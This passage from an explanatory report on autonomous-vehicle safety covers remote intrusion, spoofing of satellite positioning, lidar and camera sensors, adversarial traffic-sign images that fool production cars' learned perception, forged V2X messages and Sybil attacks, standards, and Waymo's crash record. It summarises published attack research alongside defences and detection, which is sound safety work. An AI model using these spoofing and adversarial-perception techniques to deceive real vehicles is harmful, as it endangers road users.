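The researchers demonstrated commands for the locks and the engine. They did not show control of steering or brakes, which a customer account normally cannot command. To control those, an intruder would have to find another flaw that led from the connected systems to the driving network. Starting an engine can still endanger people, for instance by filling a closed garage with exhaust fumes.

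In December 2024, the public learned that data from about 800,000 electric cars made by the Volkswagen group had been openly accessible online for months, including precise locations and owners' contact details. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) tested the mobile connections of Tesla's Model 3 and Cybertruck. It found that a false base station could hijack the connection, that outsiders could collect the car's mobile subscription identifier, and that insecure fallback modes could silently degrade the service.

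| What an attacker reaches | Possible result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored customer data | Strangers learn where a car has been | Volkswagen group, 2024 |
| Mobile connection | Remote services degrade or receive false messages | Tesla tests, 2025 |
| Customer account | Someone locates or unlocks the car, or starts its engine | Two car brands, 2026 |
| Driving network | Someone interferes with the brakes, steering or power | Jeep, 2015 |

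For a robotaxi, the operator's own accounts matter more than a passenger's. Staff may use them to change operating limits or answer queries from the car, and a false answer could still cause harm even if the brakes were isolated from the network. An intruder with an assistant's account could have given the same wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

### How attackers can deceive sensors

A **satellite positioning** receiver calculates its location by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of one microsecond in a signal's travel time corresponds to about 300 metres. The genuine signals are very weak at ground level, so the receiver can lock on to a stronger forged signal instead. The car's software may then place the car in the next lane or on another street.

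Other sensors can expose a crude forgery. If the satellite position jumps 50 metres in a second while the wheel sensors measure 15 metres of travel, the software can reject the satellite reading. A gradual change is harder to catch. A false drift of 0.1 metres per second is small enough to look like ordinary error, but after 35 seconds it reaches 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. Bulusu notes that attackers can shape false data to resemble the noise assumed by an estimator. Matching lidar measurements to a stored map, as Waymo does, provides a further check if the lidar distances are correct.

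**Lidar** also measures time. It sends out a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates the distance as:

d = ct / 2

Here, c is the speed of light and t is the time until the reflection returns. An attacker can corrupt the result by sending their own laser pulses or redirecting the genuine ones.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that flat mirrors, which need no electronics, can redirect a lidar's pulses. Suppose a mirror 10 metres ahead reflects a pulse to a wall 15 metres off to the side. The pulse returns by the same path after about 167 nanoseconds, and the lidar reports a surface 25 metres straight ahead, where the road may be empty. The lidar measures the length of the path correctly, but its software calculates the surface's position as if the path were straight. The lidar may also fail to detect the mirror.

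False lidar data can also shift a vehicle's estimated position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested this on real ground vehicles with three popular methods that locate a vehicle from its lidar measurements. To find where an attack would be most effective, it scored how strongly each measured point influenced the vulnerability of the position estimate. All three methods produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane. A car with such an error could drive off the road or follow the wrong traffic light.

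**Cameras** depend heavily on learned perception, which can react strongly to changes that look minor to a person. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by just 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the total falls by:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

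Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01, so deliberate changes can have 100 times the effect. Real networks are more complicated, but a test with random noise can still miss this kind of weakness.

Researchers have also fooled the camera systems of production cars on the road. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested images made by a method called DiffSign on the sign-reading systems of two leading brands. The researchers drove each car past the images ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the images straight ahead or to the side. Because some commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory after every pass. In 97% of all passes, the car displayed the intended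 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on OpenPilot, a level 2 driver-assistance system, and on a widely used object detector. The attacks targeted road signs and the estimated distance to the vehicle in front. The study also tested several defences, including training on manipulated images and cleaning images before the network processes them. These defences helped against some attacks but failed against others, particularly complex ones.

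### When a deceived sensor changes the driving

A false measurement has to get through several later steps before it changes the vehicle's course. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces published attacks through these steps and lists the conditions for each one. For example, when an attack hides an object from the lidar, the whole system misses the object only if lidar dominates sensor fusion. The paper's conditions for a planning error and a collision include a sustained attack and a close, moving object.

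These conditions explain why the same successful attack can have different results in different cars. A car can brake if its camera and radar still detect a pedestrian hidden from the lidar and its software gives them enough weight, but they may make no difference if the software gives lidar the most weight. The same paper describes an attack that delays detection by increasing the processing that lidar data requires. This delay is more dangerous when another vehicle is about to cross the car's path.

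A change in the vehicle's motion then changes what its sensors measure next. A slight drift might give the camera a clearer view of the lane markings and help the software correct itself, or it might move the car into a position that its neural network handles badly.

A test on recorded images cannot capture this effect, so *AD$^2$* (2026) tested complete driving agents in a closed loop, where each action affects later inputs. Each agent uses one learned system for everything from perception to driving decisions. The attacks targeted only the cameras and required no knowledge of the agents' internal calculations. They exposed enough weakness that *AD$^2$* also developed a detector for corrupted camera frames.

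| Experiment | What the attackers deceived | What the researchers measured | Evidence about the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSign | Sign readers in production cars | False sign displayed in 97% of passes | The test counted signs on the display, not changes in speed |
| *SLAMSpoof* | Lidar positioning on ground vehicles | Position errors above 4.2 metres | Leaving the road is a possible consequence |
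| Yahia and colleagues | Lidar, with mirrors | Disrupted object detection and false obstacle maps | Autoware responded with hazardous driving |
| *AD$^2$* | Cameras of learned driving agents | Robustness in a closed loop | The test covered the complete driving agent |

The experiment on production cars is the strongest evidence that an attack works on commercial equipment, but it is weak evidence of how the attack would affect driving. One car may only display a 5 km/h limit to the driver, while another that uses the same reading to control its speed could brake sharply in fast traffic.

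The tests with Autoware and complete driving agents show that deception can affect the whole driving system. None of these four experiments was carried out on a commercial robotaxi, which has more varied sensors and detailed maps. These should make an attack harder, but the experiments do not show by how much. The Tempe crash showed that varied sensors cannot make up for faults in the software they share.

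### Known attacks by criminals and others

The best-known cases of remote interference with a moving car's controls, including the Jeep attack, are research demonstrations. Criminals have mostly attacked parked cars to steal them. Some extend the signal of an owner's wireless key so that the car responds as if the key were nearby. Others exploit CAN's lack of authentication by connecting a device to the car's internal wiring and sending forged messages to unlock and start it, as thieves did with a Toyota in London in 2022. Both methods require a thief to be at the car.

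There is much less evidence of malicious use of the software flaws. According to Öz, the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited flaws includes only 17 automotive-related vulnerabilities from the period of the Gothenburg and Chalmers study. Shah and Curry reported no malicious use of the flaws at the two brands, but Mascellino notes that they did not say whether they had checked for it.

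People can deliberately disrupt robotaxis without understanding their software or breaking into a computer. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which then stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. This cautious response made the cars easy to immobilise, although stopping was probably safer than driving on with an unexplained object in view.

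More attacks may have happened than the few that have been confirmed. After a crash, an investigator may be unable to tell a forged sensor reading from an ordinary error. Bulusu identifies poor forensic records as a weakness across cyber-physical systems. In their review, Strandberg and colleagues found no published attack in which the attacker clearly altered or deleted a vehicle's records to hide traces, but they expected such attacks to become more common.

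### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

Engineers can estimate how often a connector fails from past failures, but they have no comparable rate for attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, therefore has them assess how feasible an attack would be. Its threat analysis and risk assessment proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Engineers identify what needs protection, such as the authenticity of brake commands, and the damage that could follow if they lost it.
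2. They describe a threat, such as a forged command on the brake network.
3. They rate the possible impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. They trace the paths an attacker could take, for example from the mobile connection through the telematics unit and gateway to the brakes.
5. They rate how feasible each path is, considering factors such as time, expertise and equipment.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

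Strandberg and colleagues used a simpler version of this reasoning. They scored the probability and consequence of each of 52 published attacks from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. Thirty-seven attacks scored 6 or 9, which they treated as high or critical risk. A drawback for safety work is that the method takes the highest consequence score from any category, so a severe financial loss can count as much as a severe injury.

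Hutzler and colleagues use abstract costs instead of probabilities. Their software models the vehicle as a network of components, each of which can be working, disabled, sending bad data or under an attacker's control. Experts assign a cost to each step of an attack, and the software searches for the lowest-cost path to a dangerous result.

Suppose an attacker needs 4 units of effort to compromise the telematics unit, 6 to pass the gateway and 5 to take over the brake controller, for a total of 15. If the attacker can steal a key that removes 3 units from the gateway step, and the theft takes 1, the total falls to 13. If the designers then add a monitor that takes 7 units to bypass, an attacker who puts in 13 units only triggers the fallback mode, and would need 20 to control the brakes.

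In the model, easy side routes for an attacker can matter more to resilience than a strong main barrier, and a successful defence can still leave the vehicle without its normal service. A level 2 car can then hand control to its driver, but the designers of a driverless car also need to protect the components it uses to stop.

The results depend on the experts' cost estimates, which can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new tool or finds a default password. Sensor deception is also hard to fit into a model of compromised software, because the attacker may never control any component. Designers can represent the sensor as a source of bad data, but they still have to work out whether that data would change the vehicle's course.

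### Duties under UN Regulation 155

Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* notes that standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 are often voluntary. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. The European Union has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

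Under the regulation, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must show that it has processes to identify and treat risks, test its defences, manage risks from suppliers, and detect and respond to attacks throughout a vehicle's life. It then needs approval for each vehicle type, for which it must assess the risks to that type, put suitable protections in place and test them.

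After sale, the manufacturer still has to monitor for new threats and attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-positioning messages and attacks on back-end servers, so it covers some forms of sensor deception as well as intrusion. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to manage software updates securely and track which version each vehicle has.

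An approval cannot establish that a vehicle has no exploitable flaws, because the authority sees only the maker's processes and a selection of tests, and attackers need just one weakness that the processes and tests have missed. Bitsikas and colleagues argue that their findings on Tesla's mobile connections have implications for ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN regulations, which assume that telematics are secure and resilient.

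The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own compliance with federal vehicle safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The guidance recommends layers of protection for safety-critical systems, quick detection of attacks, and designs that let a vehicle recover from them.

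## False and missing messages between vehicles

A V2X message comes from another vehicle or a roadside unit, and the receiving car's maker does not control the sender's sensors or software. If the message is false or never arrives, the receiving car may brake unnecessarily or follow too closely.

### What vehicles share, and how many do so

In the simplest exchange, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking up to ten times a second. In cooperative perception, vehicles also share what their sensors detect. Bagchi and colleagues describe two versions. In one, vehicles send processed sensor data to each other. In the other, roadside sensors track objects and a nearby computer sends the results to every vehicle in range.

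Equipped cars in Europe mostly use the simple messages, and use them to warn the driver. *It starts with a signal*, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, reports that 2.3 million Volkswagens built for Europe have this technology. Their radios reach up to 800 metres. In a critical situation the car can display a warning, according to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*. In April 2026 Traffic Technology Today reported a Toyota engineer's figures of 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units for all of Europe.

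The European Union alone has roughly 250 million cars, so about 1% at most can take part. If two cars meet at random, the chance that both have the equipment is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Even if a quarter of all cars had it, only 1 pair in 16 would both be equipped, and they could communicate only if their radios used the same standard.

China has gone further with roadside equipment than with cars. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts more than 11,000 roadside units and 20 cities with full coverage, but fewer than 30 mass-production models with the radio and a vehicle penetration of around 4% in 2025. It forecasts about 25% by 2030 if government mandates follow. In the United States, the road safety regulator withdrew a proposal to require the radios in 2023. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an industry association, presents a first "Day One Deployment District" in Atlanta as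 proof that large-scale use is feasible, but a single district is limited evidence for that claim.

European rules are also unfinished. The European Commission adopted a regulation on cooperative systems in 2019, but Parliament and the Council objected and it never took effect. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that work on a replacement has reached the stage of a workshop and a planned study. Crash-test ratings may give carmakers a more immediate reason to fit the radios. The slides *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025) say that the 2026 protocol from Euro NCAP, which awards the ratings, includes local hazard warnings sent over V2X.

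### Following at a shorter distance

Cooperative adaptive cruise control would use the messages to control the car, and it is still mostly a matter of research and trials. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows the car ahead using radar or a camera. The cooperative version adds radio messages from one or more cars ahead. Both usually follow the same spacing rule:

d = r + hv

Here d is the desired distance, r is the distance at standstill, v is the follower's speed and h is the time gap. The examples below leave out r.

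The radio helps because radar measures distance and relative speed well but cannot easily measure acceleration. In the model used in *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Acciani, Frasca and colleagues, 2019), each car therefore transmits its own acceleration command. The message takes about 0.02 seconds to arrive, while the sender takes about 0.2 seconds to begin responding to its own command. The follower can therefore learn that the car ahead is about to brake before that car starts to slow.

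In track tests for California's transport department, Caltrans, cooperative cruise control ran at gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) at 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. The shorter gaps could greatly increase road capacity. The capacity figures below are upper limits because they assume a lane full of identical cars 5 metres long, all travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph).

| Time gap | Distance | Cars per lane per hour |
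|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 15 m | 4,500 |
| 1.1 s | 27.5 m | 2,770 |
| 1.4 s | 35 m | 2,250 |

### How late messages make disturbances grow

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. In an unstable line, light braking at the front can become a hard stop further back. In *Impact of Packet Loss on CACC String Stability Performance*, Lei, van Eenennaam and colleagues apply this definition to errors in position, speed and acceleration.

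Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) is often not string stable. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) examined seven production models in car-following experiments and found all seven unstable.

A simplified model shows why delay matters so much. Suppose each follower sets its speed to the distance it measured θ seconds ago, divided by h. If the speed of the car ahead swings back and forth at ω radians per second, the follower's swing is G times as large:

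G = 1 / √(1 + h²ω² − 2hω sin(θω))

A swing of frequency ω grows whenever 2 sin(θω) is greater than hω, where h is the time gap and θ is the delay. Since sin(θω) is never more than θω, no swing grows if h is at least 2θ. With a smaller h, slow swings always grow, so the time gap has to be at least twice the delay.

A car with a total delay of 0.3 seconds can keep a gap of 0.6 seconds under this rule. If losing the radio link raises the delay to 0.7 seconds, the car needs a gap of 1.4 seconds and amplifies disturbances until it has one. At one radian per second (a swing about every 6 seconds), G rises from just under 1 to 1.3. Five such cars in a row would amplify a swing of 1 metre per second to almost 4 metres per second.

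Lost messages have a similar effect, because the receiver has to rely on older ones. If a car sends ten messages a second and three in a row are lost, the delay grows by up to 0.3 seconds. In this model, that raises the necessary gap from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

Acciani and colleagues designed a controller that accounts for lost messages. It uses one control law when a message arrives and another, based only on the car's own sensors, when none does. To keep the average behaviour the same as with a perfect link, it divides the normal weight of each message by the share of messages that arrive, so when half are lost, each one that arrives counts double. The design also limits how far the car's behaviour varies from that average. In simulation, the controller still worked when the probability of loss was high.

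The controller's weak point is its assumption that message losses are independent. A lorry between two cars, or someone jamming the radio channel, can block every message for seconds. If losses were independent, a 30% loss rate would produce ten in a row only about six times in a million.

### Opening the gap after the link fails

A car travelling at 25 metres per second with a cooperative gap of 0.6 seconds is 15 metres behind the car ahead. If its own sensors justify a gap no shorter than 1.4 seconds, or 35 metres, it has to drop back another 20 metres when the link fails. At a relative speed of 2 metres per second this takes 10 seconds, during which the car is closer than its remaining sensors justify.

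Suppose the car ahead brakes at 7 metres per second squared just as the link fails. The follower's brakes are equally strong but take effect 0.7 seconds later, so it needs a gap of 17.5 metres and has only 15. It hits the car ahead at about 5 metres per second (11 mph). With a working link and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have stopped with 7.5 metres to spare.

A car that drops back faster is exposed for less time. If it drops back at 5 metres per second, it opens the gap in 4 seconds, but the cars behind then have to slow sharply too, and the same jammer may already have cut their links.

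A better approach is to widen the gap as the network deteriorates, before it fails. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026) have each car follow an imaginary vehicle further ahead, whose speed is a weighted average of the speeds of two real ones. If cars are travelling 0.6 seconds apart but would each need a 1.4-second gap using only their own sensors, the imaginary vehicle is 1.4 seconds ahead of the follower, between the second and third cars in front of it. The follower therefore reacts to a change in speed before that change reaches the car directly in front.

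If messages take an extra 0.4 seconds, the imaginary vehicle has to be 1.8 seconds ahead, level with the third car, which is the furthest this arrangement allows. At a delay of 0.7 seconds, the cars have to increase their gaps to 0.7 seconds so that the third car is 2.1 seconds ahead. If the link fails completely, they return to gaps of 1.4 seconds.

Böhm and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on small-scale vehicles. They still need a rule for distinguishing a lasting decline in network performance from brief jitter, because a car that widened its gap at every late message would disturb the traffic. Because each car controls its distance to the imaginary vehicle, a large disturbance elsewhere in the line can also change the real gap unexpectedly. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* describes an alternative that continuously calculates a safe distance from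 whatever sensor data is available.

Cars in a string-stable line can still collide, because one follower can overshoot and close a short gap even as the disturbance shrinks along the line. Böhm and colleagues therefore draw on earlier proofs that use a stricter condition called external positivity, which requires that if the speed of the car ahead changes in one direction, the follower's response never swings the other way.

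### Why a signed message can be false

V2X messages carry digital signatures that work like those on software updates. Because the receiver usually doesn't know the sender, the sender also attaches a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the sender's key. Each message includes the time and place it was sent, so the receiver can reject a recording that someone replays later or elsewhere.

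A valid signature, like an authentication code on the CAN bus, proves only that the sender has the key, and the contents may still be wrong. The car with the bent lidar bracket would sign a report that placed the pedestrian on the pavement. A car whose satellite receiver had locked on to a forged signal would sign a report of the wrong position. Someone who had taken over a car's radio unit could sign a report of an invented hazard.

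Privacy rules make such senders harder to identify. If a car used one certificate for years, anyone with a few receivers could track it, so cars switch between short-lived certificates that do not name them. The American design gives each car about 20 that are valid in the same week. In a Sybil attack, an attacker who could use all 20 at once might appear to be 20 separate cars.

### Detecting misbehaviour

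Misbehaviour detection checks whether the contents of signed messages are believable. A receiver can reject an impossible speed or a position far outside radio range. It can also compare successive messages. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second reports braking at 7 metres per second squared, it should report a speed of 21.5 metres per second half a second later, and a position consistent with that braking.

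A careful attacker can send a series of false messages that are consistent with one another. The receiver needs independent evidence to detect them, such as its own radar or reports from other cars. Radar can provide this evidence only when the supposed vehicle should be in view. Reports from other cars are independent only if they come from separate vehicles, and in a Sybil attack one attacker poses as several.

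Checking also takes time. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 12.5 metres while it waits half a second for confirmation. If the report of braking was true, the car has lost most of the advantage the radio provided.

Receivers can report suspicious senders to the authority, which can then revoke their certificates. Revocation protects other road users later, but it does not happen in time to help the receiving car decide whether to brake.

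### Discarding extreme values

A group of vehicles can limit the influence of false messages without working out who sent them. Safi, Dibaji and Pirani (2019), in *Resilient Coordinated Movement of Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a method called resilient consensus to vehicles that have to settle into a formation at a common speed. Each vehicle assumes that at most f of its neighbours are malicious. At every update, it does the following:

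1. It calculates how far each neighbour is ahead of or behind its intended place in the formation, relative to the vehicle itself.
2. It discards the f largest values above zero and the f smallest below zero. If there are fewer than f on one side, it discards all of them.
3. It adjusts its acceleration using the remaining values and its own speed.

Suppose f is 1 and a vehicle receives the values +40, +2, +1 and −1 metres, where +40 is false. A plain average would be 10.5 metres and would pull the vehicle far forward. If the vehicle discards +40 and −1, the average of the remaining values is 1.5 metres. A less extreme false value could survive the filter, but it would then lie within the range of the honest ones and could do little harm.

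The filter works only if enough honest information gets through, so the network needs a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its vehicles, at least one group contains a vehicle that receives messages from at least r vehicles outside its group. Safi and colleagues prove that (2f + 1)-robustness is sufficient, even with delayed messages and an attacker who knows everything about the network. They also show that giving every vehicle at least 2f + 1 neighbours is not sufficient, by constructing a network that meets this condition but in which the honest vehicles never agree.

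Their simulation used five vehicles, one of them malicious. The malicious vehicle reported two false positions, alternating between them at successive time steps. Two honest vehicles updated only at even steps and the other two only at odd steps, so each pair received a different false position. Ratasich and colleagues call a fault that looks different to different observers a Byzantine failure. With some communication links missing, the honest vehicles split into two groups and stayed apart. When all five vehicles could communicate directly, they reached formation despite the false messages.

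Tolerating one malicious vehicle requires at least five vehicles, and tolerating two requires at least nine. A small group within radio range could meet this condition, but a car with only two or three equipped vehicles nearby could not. A Sybil attack would break the assumption about f, because one attacker could pose as many neighbours.

The simulated vehicles also drove in parallel lanes or relied on separate collision avoidance, so the method coordinates traffic but does not itself prevent collisions. It can also suppress accurate hazard warnings. If only one car can see a fallen motorcyclist, the others discard its report as an extreme value.

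### False objects in cooperative perception

Cooperative perception is most useful when one vehicle sees something the others cannot, which is also when a false report is hardest to check. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could send fabricated sensor data to add false objects to a victim's view or hide real ones. More than 86% of the attacks succeeded in realistic simulations, and the researchers also carried them out in real-world experiments.

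One defence is for vehicles to compare maps of the space each one observes to be free or occupied. If one car reports an obstacle where another has a clear view of empty road, at least one must be wrong. The method detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation and raised a false alarm in 3% of harmless cases.

Even with those rates, most of the detector's alarms could be false, because attacks are likely to be rare. If 1 in every 1,000 cases is an attack, then out of 100,000 cases the detector would correctly flag about 92 attacks and wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless cases. Only about 3% of its alarms would be real, and a car that ignored every flagged message would mostly discard good information. Comparing maps also requires two views of the same place. If only the attacker can see behind a parked van, the comparison cannot expose a pedestrian it invents there.

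### Whether to act on a message

If a car treated shared data only as advice, it would never brake for a message until its own sensors confirmed the hazard. This would limit what an attacker could do, but it would also lose most of the benefit of sharing data when the hazard is hidden from the car's sensors.

CARIAD cites a simulation of real accidents in which partial braking in response to V2X messages could prevent 80% of them. The figure comes from a supplier and applies to cars that brake automatically. Warnings that depend on a driver's reaction should prevent fewer accidents. eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* reports about 45,000 rear-end crashes causing injury in Germany in 2024. If 1% of cars were equipped with V2X, chance alone would put two equipped cars in fewer than five of those crashes. At 25%, the number would be about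 2,800.

Partial braking is a reasonable compromise because it does little harm if the report is false. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second receives a report of a pedestrian behind a van. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared for one second, it slows to 12 metres per second. If the pedestrian then appears, the car needs about 16 metres to stop instead of 24, assuming a half-second response and firm braking. If nobody appears, the car has lost a little time, and a driver following at a normal distance can cope. Repeated false reports could still slow traffic across a junction, so the car should give less weight to a sender whose warnings are repeatedly wrong.

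The same caution is a reason not to accept messages that make driving less careful, such as a report that a blind junction is clear. Cooperative cruise control with a 0.6-second gap depends on that kind of trust, because the car follows more closely in the expectation of an early warning. With a 1.1-second gap, the follower in the braking example would stop with 10 metres to spare even if the link failed at the worst moment. The lane would then carry about 23% more cars than with a 1.4-second gap, whereas a 0.6-second gap would double the number.

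## Why testing before release cannot settle safety

Before developers let a car drive alone, they test its driving system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a person supervising. These tests find many faults but reveal little about how often the car would crash fatally, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile. A car ten times as deadly as the average American driver would still have about a 90% chance of finishing a million test miles without killing anyone.

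### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a car has a probability r of causing a death in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without doing so is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a developer needs a run so long that a car with rate r would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes n about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

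That figure is a minimum because it applies only if no one dies during the run. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

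*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell curve to estimate that testing would take billions of miles, because the curve is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which does not depend on that curve.

The calculation assumes that r is the same in every mile, so the test roads, weather and traffic have to match those in service, and the car's software cannot change during the test. Strictly, each new version starts again from zero miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles with one version, but Waymo corrected its school bus defect within weeks of finding it. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, so earlier miles still count as some evidence, but that argument is risky because the school bus defect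 itself came from an update.

### Situations missing from the test plan

Developers can reduce the miles they need to drive by testing difficult situations on purpose, but there are too many to cover. If a road scene had only ten features, such as lighting and road surface, and each could take five values, there would be almost 9.8 million combinations. A simulator that spent one minute on each would need more than 18 years. Many computers could share the work, but the list would still omit anything its designers had not considered, such as a traffic cone on the bonnet.

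Learned perception is also hard to test because it has no complete specification. Engineers can state how much force a brake should deliver and check whether it does, but nobody can state which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian. Developers therefore test the network on labelled examples. A good score shows that the network handles those examples and suggests that it will handle similar ones.

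A defect's rarity offers little protection against an attacker. If ordinary traffic triggers it once in a billion miles, testers will probably never see it, but someone who discovers the trigger can reproduce it whenever a car passes.

These gaps are the main argument for checks during operation. Engineers cannot test every situation in advance, but software on the car can check whether conditions such as message delays and sensor agreement are still within the tested limits.

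### Waymo's record on the road

Driverless fleets now provide far more evidence than RAND had in 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in far fewer serious crashes than human-driven cars would have been over the same distance.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
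|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts come from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use a simplified calculation that treats the human rate as exact. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or about 1% to 15% of the 58 expected.

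Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts the worst injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

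The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%.

The comparison has several limits:

- It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones and closed lanes in 2026.
- It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
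- The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the results do not show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.
- It counts crashes, so it omits dangerous behaviour that happened to cause none, such as most of the school bus violations.
- It combines many software versions, including some that Waymo no longer uses.

The total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not meet the conditions of RAND's calculation, which are unchanged software and no deaths. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

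The insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with recent car models alone, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Swiss Re used a different kind of data, but it worked with Waymo, so its study is not an independent check. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that outside researchers can repeat its analysis.

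Even with these limits, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than average human drivers on the city streets they use. Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase an 82% reduction.

### Attacks and simultaneous failures

A low average is much weaker evidence about common-cause failures across a fleet. *CyRes* (Maple, Davies and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these failures with mechanical breakdowns, which strike one vehicle at a time. Adding cars quickly increases a fleet's mileage, but each year of operation still provides only one year of experience with fleet-wide failures.

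If a fleet has run for five years without a simultaneous failure, the 3/r rule gives 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than 0.6 times a year, or less than once every 20 months on average. Running 4,000 cars instead of 400 would not improve this result, but it would put more people at risk.

Even that weak limit may not hold for attacks, because the rule assumes a constant rate and attacks may begin only when someone discovers a flaw or has a reason to exploit it. Years without an attack could mean that the cars are secure or that nobody capable has tried.

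### Simulation, fault injection and formal verification

**Simulation** lets developers repeat a rare situation millions of times. They can divide the overall crash rate into the contributions of different situations:

r = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

A situation adds f × q crashes per mile, where f is how often it occurs per mile and q is the chance that it leads to a crash. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 miles. If a simulator runs 3 million such cut-ins without a crash, q is below one in a million with 95% confidence, so cut-ins add less than one crash per billion miles. Meeting that many cut-ins on the road would take 3 billion miles.

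Simulation results depend on how closely the simulated sensors and drivers resemble real ones, and they omit any situation that nobody has listed. Waymo tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused the original crashes, so the reconstructions may not reveal mistakes that only software would make.

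**Fault injection** means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Testers might turn a lidar by one degree, delay its messages by 400 milliseconds or cut the power to one computer. They would then compare the drive with an identical one without the fault, and record whether the car detected the fault, how quickly it did so and whether it stayed safe. Records of road driving provide little of this evidence because such faults are rare.

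Testers can also inject dangerous commands to measure how well a safety check works. If the check stops about 300 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of similar commands, but it may do worse on commands they did not think of. Combinations of faults are also a problem because 100 different faults can form 4,950 pairs.

**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a model of the system has a required property in every case the model covers. For example, engineers can prove that a car will stop before a stationary obstacle if its clear distance d satisfies:

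d ≥ vt + v² / 2a

where v is the car's speed, t is its response time and a is its braking deceleration. With the speed, response time and braking of the bent-bracket example, this comes to about 24 metres.

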